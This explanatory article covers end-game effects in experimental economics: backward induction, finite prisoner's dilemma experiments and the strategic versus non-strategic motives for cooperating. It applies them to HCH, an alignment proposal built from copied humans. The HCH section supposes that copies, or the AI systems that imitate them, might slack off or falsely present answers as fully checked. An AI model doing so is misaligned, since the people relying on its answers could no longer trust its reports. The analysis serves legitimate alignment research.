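# End-game effects: cooperation, effort and honesty when no future interaction remains

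## What is the end-game effect, and why does it raise a doubt about copied humans?

An end-game effect is a fall in cooperation or effort as a known last round approaches. The term comes from experimental economics, where researchers have people play the same simple game repeatedly and observe how they behave when they know that nothing will follow. The reasoning behind it applies to anyone who behaves well partly because of what may come later, such as a supplier with one delivery left on a contract or an employee in the last week of a job. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, the same reasoning casts doubt on HCH, a thought experiment in which copies of a human each answer one question and then cease to exist.

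### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. The two choose at the same moment, and neither can bind the other to a promise. With one common set of numbers, player A earns the following points, and player B's points mirror them:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
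|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| A defects | 5 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested accomplices who must each decide whether to confess. A game has this structure if a player earns most by defecting alone, less when both cooperate, less still when both defect, and least by cooperating alone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997).

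Suppose the same two people play exactly ten rounds, both know this, and each cares only about their own total. In the last round, if B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A earns more by defecting either way, and the same holds for B, so both defect and each earns 1.

Cooperating in round 9 cannot win goodwill for round 10, because both players will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Each player can therefore treat the last round as a fixed extra point. If B cooperates in round 9, A's total for the two rounds is 6 after defecting and 4 after cooperating; if B defects, the totals are 2 and 1. A therefore does better by defecting in either case. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, because the fixed extra grows to 2 points in round 8, 3 in round 7 and 9 in round 1, but never depends on the present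 choice. So both players defect from the start and finish with 10 points each, where steady cooperation would have given them 30.

Game theorists call this method backward induction. A player works out the best choice in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first. In a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the number of rounds is fixed and the players know it in advance, the only strategies that are best replies to each other from every point in the game are for both players to defect in every round. Real players do not follow this reasoning exactly, and often cooperate until close to the end.

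The unraveling depends on knowing which round is the last. Suppose instead that after every round there is a chance *d* of another one, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3/(1 − *d*) points. A player who defects at once earns 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). The two amounts are equal when *d* is one half, which matches the general threshold for such games in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2012). At *d* = 0.9 the game lasts ten rounds on average, the same length as before, but cooperating now brings an expected 30 points and defecting at once brings 14. Ten rounds are therefore enough to make cooperation worthwhile when the players don't know which round will be the last.

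Backward induction also works only if each player is sure that the other is selfish and rational, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a slight doubt about this can make it sensible to cooperate for a while.

### Contributions and effort

Many of the experiments use a public goods game, in which each contribution benefits everyone in a group but costs the contributor more than it returns to them. Suppose four people hold 20 tokens each, and every token put into a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of them. A contributor gives up 1 token and gets 0.4 back, while the group receives 1.6 in total. If all four put in everything, each ends with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. One person who contributes nothing while the other three give everything ends with 44. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) point out in *Cooperation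 in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that with two players and two choices, this game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation unravels in the same way when the players know which round is last.

In the gift-exchange game, a firm pays a wage and the worker then freely chooses a level of effort, with more effort costing the worker more. In the version that Gächter and Falk (2002), in *Reputation and Reciprocity*, ran with students in Vienna, the firm offered a wage between 20 and 120 units of experimental money, and a worker who accepted it chose an effort level between 0.1 and 1.0. The lowest effort cost the worker nothing and the highest cost 18. The firm earned 120 minus the wage, multiplied by the effort; the worker earned the wage minus the cost of effort and a fixed charge of 20. At a wage of 60 and an effort of 0.7, which costs 10, the firm earns 42 and the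 worker 30. If the worker dropped to the minimum effort, the worker would earn 40 and the firm 6. A selfish worker therefore always chooses 0.1, and a firm that foresees this offers 21, the lowest wage that leaves the worker with any earnings. The firm then earns 9.9 and the worker 1.

Backward induction applies here even within a single round, because the worker moves second and the firm has no later move in which to respond. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn will be ripe tomorrow expects no help once his neighbor's harvest is in, so he refuses to help today, and both lose their crops. Of these games, gift exchange is closest to the position of someone with a question to answer, because one person does work that another benefits from but can't enforce.

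### Two kinds of cooperation

People cooperate from two different motives. Reuben and Suetens call cooperation strategic when people choose it only for the rewards it brings in future interactions. Cooperation is non-strategic when a person would choose it even if no interaction followed, for example out of fairness or conscience.

For most of a repeated game, an observer can't tell a reciprocator from an imitator. A reciprocator returns good treatment at a cost even when no later reward is possible. An imitator is self-interested but behaves like a reciprocator until the last round. In a ten-round game, both answer a generous wage with high effort in rounds 1 to 9, but only the reciprocator does so in round 10.

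A selfish player can have good reason to imitate a reciprocator. In round 9 of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, such a player might face a partner who is about to cooperate. With probability *p*, the partner is a reciprocator, who will cooperate again in round 10 if the player cooperates now. Otherwise the partner will defect in round 10. A selfish player who defects now earns 5 and then 1, for a total of 6. One who cooperates now and defects in round 10 earns 3, and then 5 with probability *p* or 1 otherwise. Waiting earns more on average if *p* exceeds one half. This kind of strategic cooperation therefore makes sense only if enough partners are willing to cooperate even when they can gain nothing from it.

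If every cooperator were an imitator, cooperation would stop completely at the end, and if every cooperator were a reciprocator who fully trusted the others, it wouldn't fall at all. But the size of the fall doesn't directly give the number of imitators, because a reciprocator who expects the partner to stop cooperating may stop too.

It also matters whether the players have met before. In a one-shot game, people play once with a partner they will not meet again, so they have no strategic reason to cooperate. A selfish player has the same incentives in a last round, because in both cases the partner cannot do anything later. But by the last of ten rounds, each player may have earned the other's gratitude or resentment and formed expectations about what the other will do. A one-shot player can respond only to what happens within the single game, such as the wage offered. Gächter and Falk built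 their experiment around this contrast. In it, 60 participants faced a new partner in each of ten periods, while 56 others kept the same partner for all ten and knew it. Comparing the two groups shows how a shared past and the prospect of meeting again together affect behavior.

### Copies that answer one question

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it with the machine's help. So when Hugh consults it, he in effect consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit.

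Christiano proposed HCH as a standard for amplified human judgment, and called it the best way he had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. Developers could then try to train AI systems to approximate that standard, which is how HCH became part of iterated amplification, Christiano's wider proposal for building capable systems that stay true to human judgment. In another version of the text, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, he called it "a pretty problematic model" that had few alternatives.

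The endless chain can produce an answer if each copy does some of the work. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, gave the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it but sees that he could if he had three smaller results, so he asks for each of them separately. The copy given the first result finds it still too hard and splits it again. Further down the chain, a copy receives a piece small enough to prove directly. Each copy then combines the proofs it gets back into an answer for whoever asked it.

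Another commenter, cousin_it, considered a version of the scheme with ten levels, in which each human thinks for one day and asks ten questions of the level below. A full tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and roughly three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that it could "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with a somewhat stronger version of the model, though he said most people were less optimistic.

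Christiano's definition of HCH does not specify what happens to a copy after it answers. The idea that a copy lives briefly and is then deleted comes from later debate and is one way of picturing HCH. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, recalls in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that Christiano had described people "living for a single day", and he reasons about copies that run for at most one day before termination. The limit is there because training needs many examples of finished human work, and developers could not collect enough of them if each took a month. Yudkowsky warned that he might be misreading the proposal. Christiano, whose replies appear in the same text, accepted much of his account of the difficulties but not his account of Christiano's current beliefs. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research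 organization Ought, describes a variant in which the asker can send follow-up messages to a copy.

The doubt concerns the stark picture, in which a duplicated human answers one question and is gone. Here, "the copy" means that duplicate, and "the original" means the living person who was copied. Nobody can make such copies today, and the versions that a developer could build replace the copy with an algorithm's prediction of the human. But the algorithm still has to predict the human's behavior, so if a human in the copy's position would answer carelessly, a faithful imitation would be careless too.

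### The doubt in four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. People answer carefully and honestly partly for the sake of reputation and reciprocity.
2. Those reasons need a later time at which someone can reward or punish the same person.
3. The copy has no later time, and knows it.
4. So the copy answers less carefully or less honestly than the original would.

Step 1 is a claim about human motives, and the word "partly" is important in it. For the argument to work, only some care has to be strategic, meaning that an ordinary expert puts some of the effort into a careful answer because clients and colleagues will remember it.

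Step 2 uses the same logic as round 10. A player who counts only their own total gives no weight to a reward that arrives after they have gone or goes to somebody else, because it adds nothing to that total.

The third step makes the copy's situation more extreme than anything in a laboratory. A participant who defects in the last round still collects the money and goes home to friends and an employer, while the copy has no home to go to. The step also assumes something about what the copy knows. This matters, as it does in the ten-round game, because cooperation does not unravel when nobody knows when the end will come. Richard Kennaway, a reader of Christiano's post, asked whether a simulated Hugh at the bottom of the chain would know that he was at the bottom. The definition leaves open both this and whether a copy would know that it was a copy.

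The conclusion is comparative, so it leaves open how large the loss would be and which other reasons for care a copy might keep. It covers two kinds of failure. Thinking is work, the copy has a single day, and whoever asked gets the benefit of a good answer, so the copy might stop early, like the worker who takes the wage and chooses an effort of 0.1. It might also write as though it had checked everything, which is a failure of honesty as well as effort and much harder for the reader to spot.

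Even a modest loss could matter when each answer depends on others. If a copy sends out ten sub-questions and each has a one-in-twenty chance of a careless reply, the copy will get at least one careless reply about 40 percent of the time, and this repeats at every level above the lowest. That figure assumes the lapses are independent, but they are unlikely to be, because every copy is the same person with the same motives, and a reason to slack that moved one could move the others too.

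## When do people stop cooperating if they know which round is the last?

People who know that a prisoner's dilemma has ten rounds usually cooperate through most of them and stop near the end, although backward induction would have selfish players defect from round 1. Defecting in round 10 requires no beliefs about the partner, but the earlier a player defects by this reasoning, the more certain they must be about the partner. Defecting in round 1 requires nine nested beliefs, and doubt about any of them can be a reason to keep cooperating for longer.

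### Why a selfish player may wait

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) built a theory of cooperation on that doubt in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. According to their abstract, incomplete information about the players' options, motivation or behavior can explain why people cooperate in a finite game.

In the ten-round game from before, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round and mutual defection earns each 1. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the partner 0. Suppose A thinks B may be a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates until the partner defects and defects from then on, but B is in fact selfish.

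If B defects in round 1, B earns 5 points, but A learns that B is not a conditional cooperator, because a conditional cooperator would never defect first. Both then defect in the remaining nine rounds, and B finishes with 14 points. If both instead cooperate until B defects in round 10, B earns 3 points nine times and then 5, for a total of 32. Even if A defects first, in round 8, B earns 21 points from the first seven rounds, none from the eighth and 2 from the last two, for a total of 23. B earns more by passing for a conditional cooperator than by defecting in round 1, as long as A cooperates for at least the first three rounds.

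A is selfish too. Let *q* be the chance that B is a conditional cooperator, and suppose A fears that a selfish B would defect straight away. A could cooperate through round 9 and defect in round 10, unless B defects first, in which case A would defect from then on. That plan earns 32 points against a conditional cooperator and 9 against a selfish B. Defecting from the start earns 14 against a conditional cooperator and 10 against a selfish B. So A risks 1 point for the chance of gaining 18, and cooperating is better if *q* is above 1/19, or about 5 percent.

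The chance that A needs for cooperation to be worthwhile rises as the end approaches, because fewer rounds remain in which A can benefit from it. With *n* rounds left, the required chance is 1/(2*n* − 1), or 11 percent with five rounds left, 20 percent with three and 33 percent with two. In the last round, no belief about B makes cooperation worthwhile.

A also overestimates the risk of an immediate defection, because a selfish B can make the same calculation about A and decide to wait. Once both players expect even selfish partners to cooperate early, the risk of a partner defecting and the temptation to defect first both shift toward the end of the game. In the equilibria that are best for the players, they cooperate until the last few rounds.

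Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that entirely rational players can cooperate in this way even if none of them is a conditional cooperator, as long as they think it likely enough that others are. But if people play many such games with different partners, they can find out whether that belief is true. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether cooperation lasts in the long run. Cooperation should shrink if everyone is only imitating a conditional cooperator, but it may last if enough people really are conditional cooperators.

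The theory in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) drops the assumption that a player can treat the last round differently from the others. Each player chooses a single probability of following a rule, and that probability applies at every point in the game. For example, a player with the conditional cooperator's rule who wants to defect in round 10 can do so only by following the rule less reliably throughout the game, which also makes defection in rounds 1 to 9 more likely.

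Suppose the partner always follows the rule and the player becomes very slightly less reliable. The player's first lapse is then about equally likely to come in any of the ten rounds. The player gains 2 points in that round, by earning 5 rather than 3, but loses at least 2 points in every later round because the partner now defects. On average 4.5 rounds remain after the lapse, so the player loses at least 9 points on average to gain 2. In a two-round game only half a round remains on average, so the expected loss is about 1 point, less than the 2 points gained. The break-even length is three rounds. Seven proves that with these payoffs, full cooperation is an equilibrium of this restricted kind in every game of three rounds or more. His condition for public goods games also gives three rounds for the earlier example, with four people and a return of 0.4 tokens.

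This result is theoretical, with no new data, and the restriction excludes the pattern most often seen in experiments, where a player cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 10. It might still describe a person who is honest out of settled habit and stays honest in the last round because they don't decide again each time.

### Two experiments that disagreed

Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, gave people enough practice to show how the round in which they stop cooperating changes with experience. The participants were 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld. Each played 25 games of ten rounds, keeping the same anonymous opponent within a game and changing opponents between games. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs, and mutual defection paid each 10. If only one player defected,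 the defector gained 145 pfennigs and the other lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms and gave their choices by intercom. They also said what they expected the opponent to do and wrote down a reason for every choice.

The students learned to cooperate before they learned to stop cooperating near the end of a game. Selten and Stoecker looked for games in which both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then, once either had defected, both defected until the end. This pattern appeared in 18 percent of the first five games and 96 percent of the last five. They saw this as a problem for the theory of Kreps and colleagues, which implies that even beginners would show the pattern.

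From the 13th game on, when almost every student had met the pattern, Selten and Stoecker tracked the round in which each one intended to defect. The average fell from round 9.2 in game 13 to round 7.4 in game 25. The students played in six separate groups, and intended defection moved earlier much faster in some groups than in others. By the last game, one group's average was 5.5 and another's was still 9.0. Three students never intended to defect, and their written reasons showed that they were cooperating on principle.

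Selten and Stoecker explained the drift with a simple learning model. A student whose opponent defects first will, with some probability, plan to defect one round earlier next time. A student who defects first can't tell how long the opponent would have kept cooperating, so may try defecting one round later. In a small group that played forever, these adjustments would eventually eliminate cooperation. But they cautioned that small errors in the model could change that conclusion, and that the round in which cooperation ends might stabilize instead.

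The figures for intended defection are partly estimates. In 198 of 621 cases the opponent defected first, so the researchers could not observe when the student would have defected. They used the student's written reasons to determine this in 84 of those cases and estimated it in the other 114. The set of games behind each average also changed from one game to the next, and some of the apparent drift could come from that change, as Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel note in their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

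Andreoni and Miller reported the opposite trend in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). The 14 participants in their main condition played 20 games of ten rounds, again changing partners between games. From the first game to the last, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 to 5.5, cooperation in round 1 rose from 36 to 86 percent, and cooperation in round 10 fell from 14 percent to zero.

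Andreoni and Miller designed the experiment to test the theory of Kreps and colleagues. In one condition, each player had a 50 percent chance of facing a computer that cooperated first and then copied the player's previous choice. In another, the chance was only 0.1 percent, and in a third, people played 200 one-shot games. Averaged over all the games, people generally cooperated most when they had a 50 percent chance of facing the computer, and least in the one-shot games. People therefore cooperated more when they had better reason to think that a partner would cooperate in return, as the theory implies.

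A later experiment counts against the theory. Cox and colleagues (2015), whose work Embrey and colleagues summarize, had the two players move one after the other. They showed the first mover how the second mover had behaved in an earlier experiment, which removed much of the uncertainty that the theory depends on. Under the theory, cooperation should have fallen, but it rose. Cox and colleagues proposed instead that players decide how long to cooperate from a rough guess about the opponent, without working out what the opponent believes about them.

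### How both findings can be right

Embrey and colleagues applied the same analysis to the raw data from five earlier experiments, which had 340 participants in all and included Andreoni and Miller's but not Selten and Stoecker's. They found that the average round of first defection reflects two kinds of learning, one that makes it later and one that makes it earlier.

People first learn to use a threshold strategy. A player with a threshold of 8 cooperates through round 7 and defects from round 8 onward. If either player defects sooner, the threshold player defects for the rest of the game. Beginners often do something less orderly, such as defecting in round 1 and then trying to restore cooperation. In the earlier experiments with eight or ten rounds, less than half of the play in the first game fitted a threshold strategy. By the last game, the share was above three quarters in all but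 one version.

This kind of learning can make people look more cooperative even if their plans have not changed. Embrey and colleagues give the example of a player who plans to cooperate for four rounds and defect from round 5. In early games she carries out the plan correctly only 60 percent of the time, and sometimes defects too soon. Later she always carries it out, so her average round of first defection rises.

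Once people use threshold strategies, they have a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose the partner in a ten-round game will cooperate through round 7 and defect from round 8. With the usual payoffs, the player's totals are as follows:

| Player first defects in | Total points |
|---|---|
| Round 6 | 15 + 5 + 4 = 24 |
| Round 7 | 18 + 5 + 3 = 26 |
| Round 8 | 21 + 3 = 24 |
| Round 9 or later | 21 + 0 + 2 = 23 |

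Stopping in round 7 is best because it earns the 5 points for defecting alone in the last round in which the partner still cooperates. In general, the best reply to a partner who stops in round *m* is to stop in round *m* − 1. If the partner reasons the same way, the best reply is to stop in round *m* − 2, and so on back to round 1. Backward induction is this same chain of replies, which people here go through slowly and by experience.

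Andreoni and Miller averaged over all games, including early ones where cooperation never started, so their figure mostly reflected people learning to cooperate. Selten and Stoecker followed practiced players in games where cooperation had already taken hold, and saw the thresholds move earlier. Embrey and colleagues found both movements in a new experiment. In its most cooperative version, the average round of first defection rose at first. But among pairs who both cooperated in round 1, the first defection came earlier with practice, and the most common breakdown point moved about one round earlier for every ten games.

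Recorded conversations help explain why the thresholds move so slowly. In another experiment that Embrey and colleagues describe, Kagel and McGee (2016) had teams of two discuss each choice before making it. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, but they didn't consider that their opponents might be planning the same thing. A team that reasons like this shortens cooperation by one round at a time, whereas full backward induction would lead it to defect from round 1 immediately.

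### Why people cooperate more in longer games

In the five earlier experiments, people cooperated more when a game had more rounds. The usual explanation is that longer chains of backward reasoning are harder to follow. Embrey and colleagues suggested instead that in a longer game, players have more rounds to benefit from successful cooperation, while the risk of trying it stays the same, because a player who responds to defection with defection is exploited only once.

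They measured this balance with one number. First they rescaled the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Then *g* is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, *l* is the loss from cooperating with a defector, and *H* is the number of rounds. Compare a conditional cooperator with a player who always defects:

- The conditional cooperator earns *H* against another conditional cooperator and −*l* against a player who always defects.
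- A player who always defects earns 1 + *g* against a conditional cooperator and 0 against another player who always defects.

If *p* is the chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator, the two strategies earn the same on average when *pH* − (1 − *p*)*l* = *p*(1 + *g*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* = *l* / ((*H* − 1) + *l* − *g*).

A low *p* means that a player needs little trust to start cooperating. In the ten-round game used so far, *g* is 1 and *l* is one half, so *p* is 1/17, or about 6 percent. A's earlier figure was slightly lower, 1/19, because A planned to defect in round 10.

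Embrey and colleagues then tested the idea on undergraduates at New York University, who played 20 or 30 games each. In every version mutual cooperation paid 51 units and mutual defection 39. In the difficult game a lone defector earned 87 and the partner 5; in the easy game they earned 63 and 22. After rescaling, the difficult game has *g* = 3 and *l* = 2.83, and the easy game has *g* = 1 and *l* = 1.42. (One passage of the paper gives *g* as 2.5 for the difficult game, but the payoffs and a later table both give 3.) Some groups played games of four rounds and others games of eight, which makes four versions:

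| Version | Value of *p* | Cooperation in first round, games 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 1–15 | Cooperation in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 2.83 / (3 + 2.83 − 3) = 1.00 | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 2.83 / (7 + 2.83 − 3) = 0.41 | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 1.42 / (3 + 1.42 − 1) = 0.41 | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 1.42 / (7 + 1.42 − 1) = 0.19 | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

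First-round cooperation is closely and inversely related to *p*, the probability of meeting a conditional cooperator needed for cooperating to break even. In the difficult four-round game, *p* is 1, and few people cooperated in the first round. In the easy eight-round game, *p* is about 0.2, and nearly nine in ten did.

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs in the two middle versions so that *p* would be the same in both, although one game is twice as long as the other. If people cooperated because they couldn't follow a long chain of reasoning, the longer game should have produced clearly more cooperation. The difference was not statistically significant. But cooperation was still 12 percentage points higher in the longer game in the second half of the sessions, and each version had only three sessions, so length may have some small effect of its own.

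Dal Bó (2005), whose data are part of the reanalysis, compared games of a fixed length with games that ended at random but lasted just as long on average. First-round cooperation was much higher when players didn't know which round would be the last.

Cooperation also depends on how quickly players can react. Friedman and Oprea (2012), whose data are part of the reanalysis, compared eight-round games with a continuous-time version in which players could respond to a defection almost at once. Cooperation was much higher in continuous time, because a defector gained only briefly before the partner retaliated.

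### How much cooperation is left in the last round

Cooperation in round 1 differed greatly among the four versions, but with practice, last-round cooperation fell to between 3 and 4 percent in all of them. Last-round cooperation varied more in the older experiments, from 10 to 37 percent in the first game people played and from zero to 27 percent in the final game. It fell between those two games in nine of the eleven versions. The two highest final figures, 23 and 27 percent, came from the versions with the smallest gain from defecting, and people in the version with 27 percent had played only two games.

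These rates understate how many people would cooperate to the end with a partner who did the same. By the last round many pairs have already stopped cooperating, and a conditional cooperator who has seen the partner defect will defect too.

The fall between the first game and the last also suggests that defecting at the end is partly learned. A copy in HCH that answers a single question has no earlier endings of its own to learn from, so in that respect it is more like a beginner than a student in her thirtieth game. However, the person it was copied from may have learned much the same lesson from one-off dealings in ordinary life.

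People also cooperate to some extent in one-shot games, where no future reward can explain it. According to Embrey and colleagues, Cooper and colleagues (1996) compared 20 one-shot games with two ten-round games. The cooperation rate was higher throughout the repeated games, but it was well above zero in both formats. Cooper and colleagues concluded that reputation and altruism both played a part, and that neither could explain the whole pattern alone.

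### What happens after weeks of practice

A laboratory session is too short to show whether the round at which people stop cooperating would eventually move back to round 1. Embrey and colleagues therefore fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated many more games. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80 percent after 1,000 games, though it was slowly declining. Payoffs explained most of this difference. When the simulated participants from that game were given the difficult payoffs instead, their cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games. The size of the loss from cooperating a little too long also matters. In the easy eight-round game, it was so small that people had little reason to correct the mistake.

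Leaving the most cooperative people out of the simulation sped up the decline, but apparently not by much. That would suggest that a few committed cooperators cannot do much to keep everyone else cooperating. But the estimates came from at most 30 games per person, which may be too few to tell a committed cooperator from someone who has not yet given up.

Mao and colleagues got around this limit by having the same people, recruited online in the United States and Canada, play 20 ten-round games a day on 20 consecutive weekdays in August 2015. Of the 113 who began, 94 finished, after playing about 375 games each. Players earned 5 points each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection, 7 for defecting alone and 1 for cooperating alone. By the formula above, *p* is 1/9, or about 0.11, so these conditions were even more favorable to cooperation than those of the easy eight-round game.

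For the first week, the results resembled those of earlier experiments. Cooperation was high in the early rounds of each game and dropped at the end, and from day to day it fell further in rounds 9 and 10. The decline then nearly stopped, and from the seventh day on, Mao and colleagues detected no significant day-to-day change in when people first defected. Over the whole experiment, people cooperated in more than 84 percent of their choices.

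The players divided into two groups. Fifty-eight of them behaved as the theory of Kreps and colleagues suggests, cooperating at first and then moving to thresholds between round 7 and round 10. The other 36, almost 40 percent, kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, including in round 10. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. They earned less than the other players every day from the second day on, so they had plenty of evidence that their strategy was costing them money.

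A survey at the end of the experiment supported this division. Thirty-eight people said they had deliberately cooperated as long as their partner did and had resisted the temptation to defect first, and 33 of them were among the 36 whom Mao and colleagues had identified from their choices. Some said they wanted a good result for both players, and others mentioned fairness or guilt about defecting first. But some thought cooperation was in their own interest over such a long experiment, and others gave no reason beyond the rule itself. So non-strategic motives explain part of this cooperation, but perhaps not all.

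The resilient cooperators can also explain why the other players stopped moving their thresholds to earlier rounds. Suppose 40 percent of partners never defect first and all the rest now defect from round 7. A selfish player who defects from round 6 earns 7 points in that round and 3 in each of the last four, for a total of 19. A selfish player who waits until round 10 earns 27 points over the same five rounds against a resilient cooperator and 15 against anyone else, or 19.8 on average, so defecting one round before the rest is no longer the best choice. In a simulation by Mao and colleagues with 40 percent resilient cooperators, the most common threshold settled at round 9 and cooperation stayed stable for at least 4,000 games. When fewer than about 10 percent were resilient, cooperation unraveled back to round 1.

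Between 15 and 20 percent of the games contained no defection, which is about what random pairing would produce if 40 percent of players never defected first. So at least 15 percent of last-round choices were cooperative, even after weeks of practice. That is several times the 3 to 4 percent that Embrey and colleagues found among experienced students. The gap may be partly due to the favorable payoffs, and partly to the participants, who cooperated unusually often from the first day. They could also have guessed that they would meet the same people again, although they could never recognize them, so round 10 may not have felt like a true last round to some of them.

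A single session would also have overstated the number of committed cooperators. On the first day, far more than 40 percent of the players seemed to cooperate regardless of the round. Some of them later wrote that they had started with good intentions but gave up after partners repeatedly took advantage of them in the final rounds, defecting first in round 10, then in round 9 and eventually in round 8.

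A single very long game produces a different pattern, because the players reach the end only once. In the 1960s, Rapoport and Chammah reported that cooperation eventually recovered when the same pair played hundreds of rounds. A British replication published in 2018 had pairs play 300 rounds without a break and found no general decline in cooperation, only a drop in the last few rounds. Although those players had almost 300 rounds to learn about their partner, they hadn't been through an earlier ending that could teach them when that partner would stop cooperating.

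## Does cooperation fall because the future is gone, or because people expect less of each other?

A player who defects only in the last round may be an imitator, or a reciprocator who expected her partner to defect. Asking players what they expect doesn't show which she is because, as Reuben and Suetens note, stated expectations change in much the same way as actual choices. Some researchers doubt that either motive explains much. They argue that players start out confused, cooperate partly by mistake, and stop as they learn which choices earn them more.

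The answer bears on whether a copy in HCH has reason to slack off. If people stop cooperating only because they fear that their partners will, the copy has little reason to, since the asker has already asked the question by the time the copy starts work and can no longer let it down. But the copy is in much the same position as people who stop because no future interaction remains.

### A separate choice for the last period

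Reuben and Suetens devised an experiment to separate the two motives and ran it with 180 students at Tilburg University in 2007. Each student played a prisoner's dilemma with one partner, and after every period there was a 60 percent chance of another. One player moved first and the other second. In the main version, which 30 pairs played, the first mover made two choices in each period: one in case the period turned out to be the last, and one in case the game went on. The second mover made four, because she could also respond differently to cooperation and to defection. The pair learned which case applied only after they had both chosen.

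Each player earned 22 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 33 and the partner 10. With these payoffs, players who know each other to be selfish can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another period is at least 11/18, or 61 percent. Reuben and Suetens deliberately set the chance just below this threshold. A selfish player therefore had a reason to cooperate only if the partner might be a reciprocator, which is also the case in a game with a fixed number of rounds.

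The second mover decides separately how to respond if her partner cooperates and if her partner defects. Her choices reveal her motive because they don't depend on what she expects her partner to do.

| Second mover's plan | Share of all plans | Share of cooperative choices |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% | none |
| Return cooperation only if the game goes on (imitator) | 33% | 57% |
| Return cooperation in both cases (reciprocator) | 6% | 14% |
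| Always cooperate | 5% | 17% |
| Other plans | 13% | 12% |

Most of the cooperation was therefore strategic. When the first mover cooperated, 48 percent of second movers also cooperated if the game was continuing, but only 21 percent if it was ending. The imitators had some reason for their plan, because first movers cooperated in 79 percent of continuing periods after a second mover had cooperated and in 28 percent after one had defected. But imitation earned them 48.0 points, almost the same as the 48.1 they would have earned by always defecting.

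Across both roles, cooperation was about 33 percentage points lower in the last period than in the others. Reuben and Suetens split that fall into three parts. Second movers who had been cooperating strategically accounted for 13.6 points. First movers who cooperated while the game went on but expected defection at the end accounted for 18.6 points. The remaining 0.8 points came from second movers responding to a first mover's defection.

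More than half of the fall, then, came from people correctly expecting less of their partners. A first mover who cooperated in the last period could expect cooperation in return about one time in five, so cooperating earned 12.5 points on average, while defecting earned about 16. First movers anticipated that imitators would stop cooperating, and the imitators stopped because no future interaction remained. Reuben and Suetens concluded that the pattern closely resembles what would happen if all cooperation were strategic and everyone foresaw its end.

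These figures come from few people. Six percent of second movers is about two students, and just as many plans were to defect while the game went on and return cooperation only at the end, which neither motive explains. The split also depends partly on who was paired with whom. Averaged over all possible pairings, the share due to strategic second movers falls to 8.9 of the 30.1 points. The students played the game only once, though, and Reuben and Suetens think practice might have produced more strategic cooperation. They also ran two other versions, in which players knew before choosing whether the period was the last, and found no significant differences in behavior.

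### Calculation or habit

Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, reached a similar result with a different game. In every period, a computer drew a payoff for each of two players. One payoff could be negative, but the two never added up to less than zero. If either player vetoed the payoffs, both got nothing. Accepting a loss was therefore a favor to the partner, who had time to return it because the game lasted at least six periods and then had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each one.

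Selfish players who look ahead should accept losses up to some fixed size, however much the partner gains. People who care about the partner should accept a larger loss when the partner gains more, and people who repay kindness should accept more from a partner who has been generous. Of the 132 students at New York University, Cabral and colleagues classified 74.2 percent as strictly selfish, 19.2 percent as caring somewhat about the partner's payoff, and 3.7 percent as repaying kindness. Students who kept the same partner for the whole session accepted losses of up to about 19 points on average, while those who changed partners between games accepted 10 to 13.

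This classification shows which payoffs people responded to, but gives less evidence of why. Someone who accepts any small loss out of habit would count as selfish, as would someone who never accepts a loss. The 74 percent therefore doesn't measure how much cooperation was strategic. In the version published in 2014, Cabral and colleagues kept their main conclusion but added that past kindness affects behavior in "a more subtle way".

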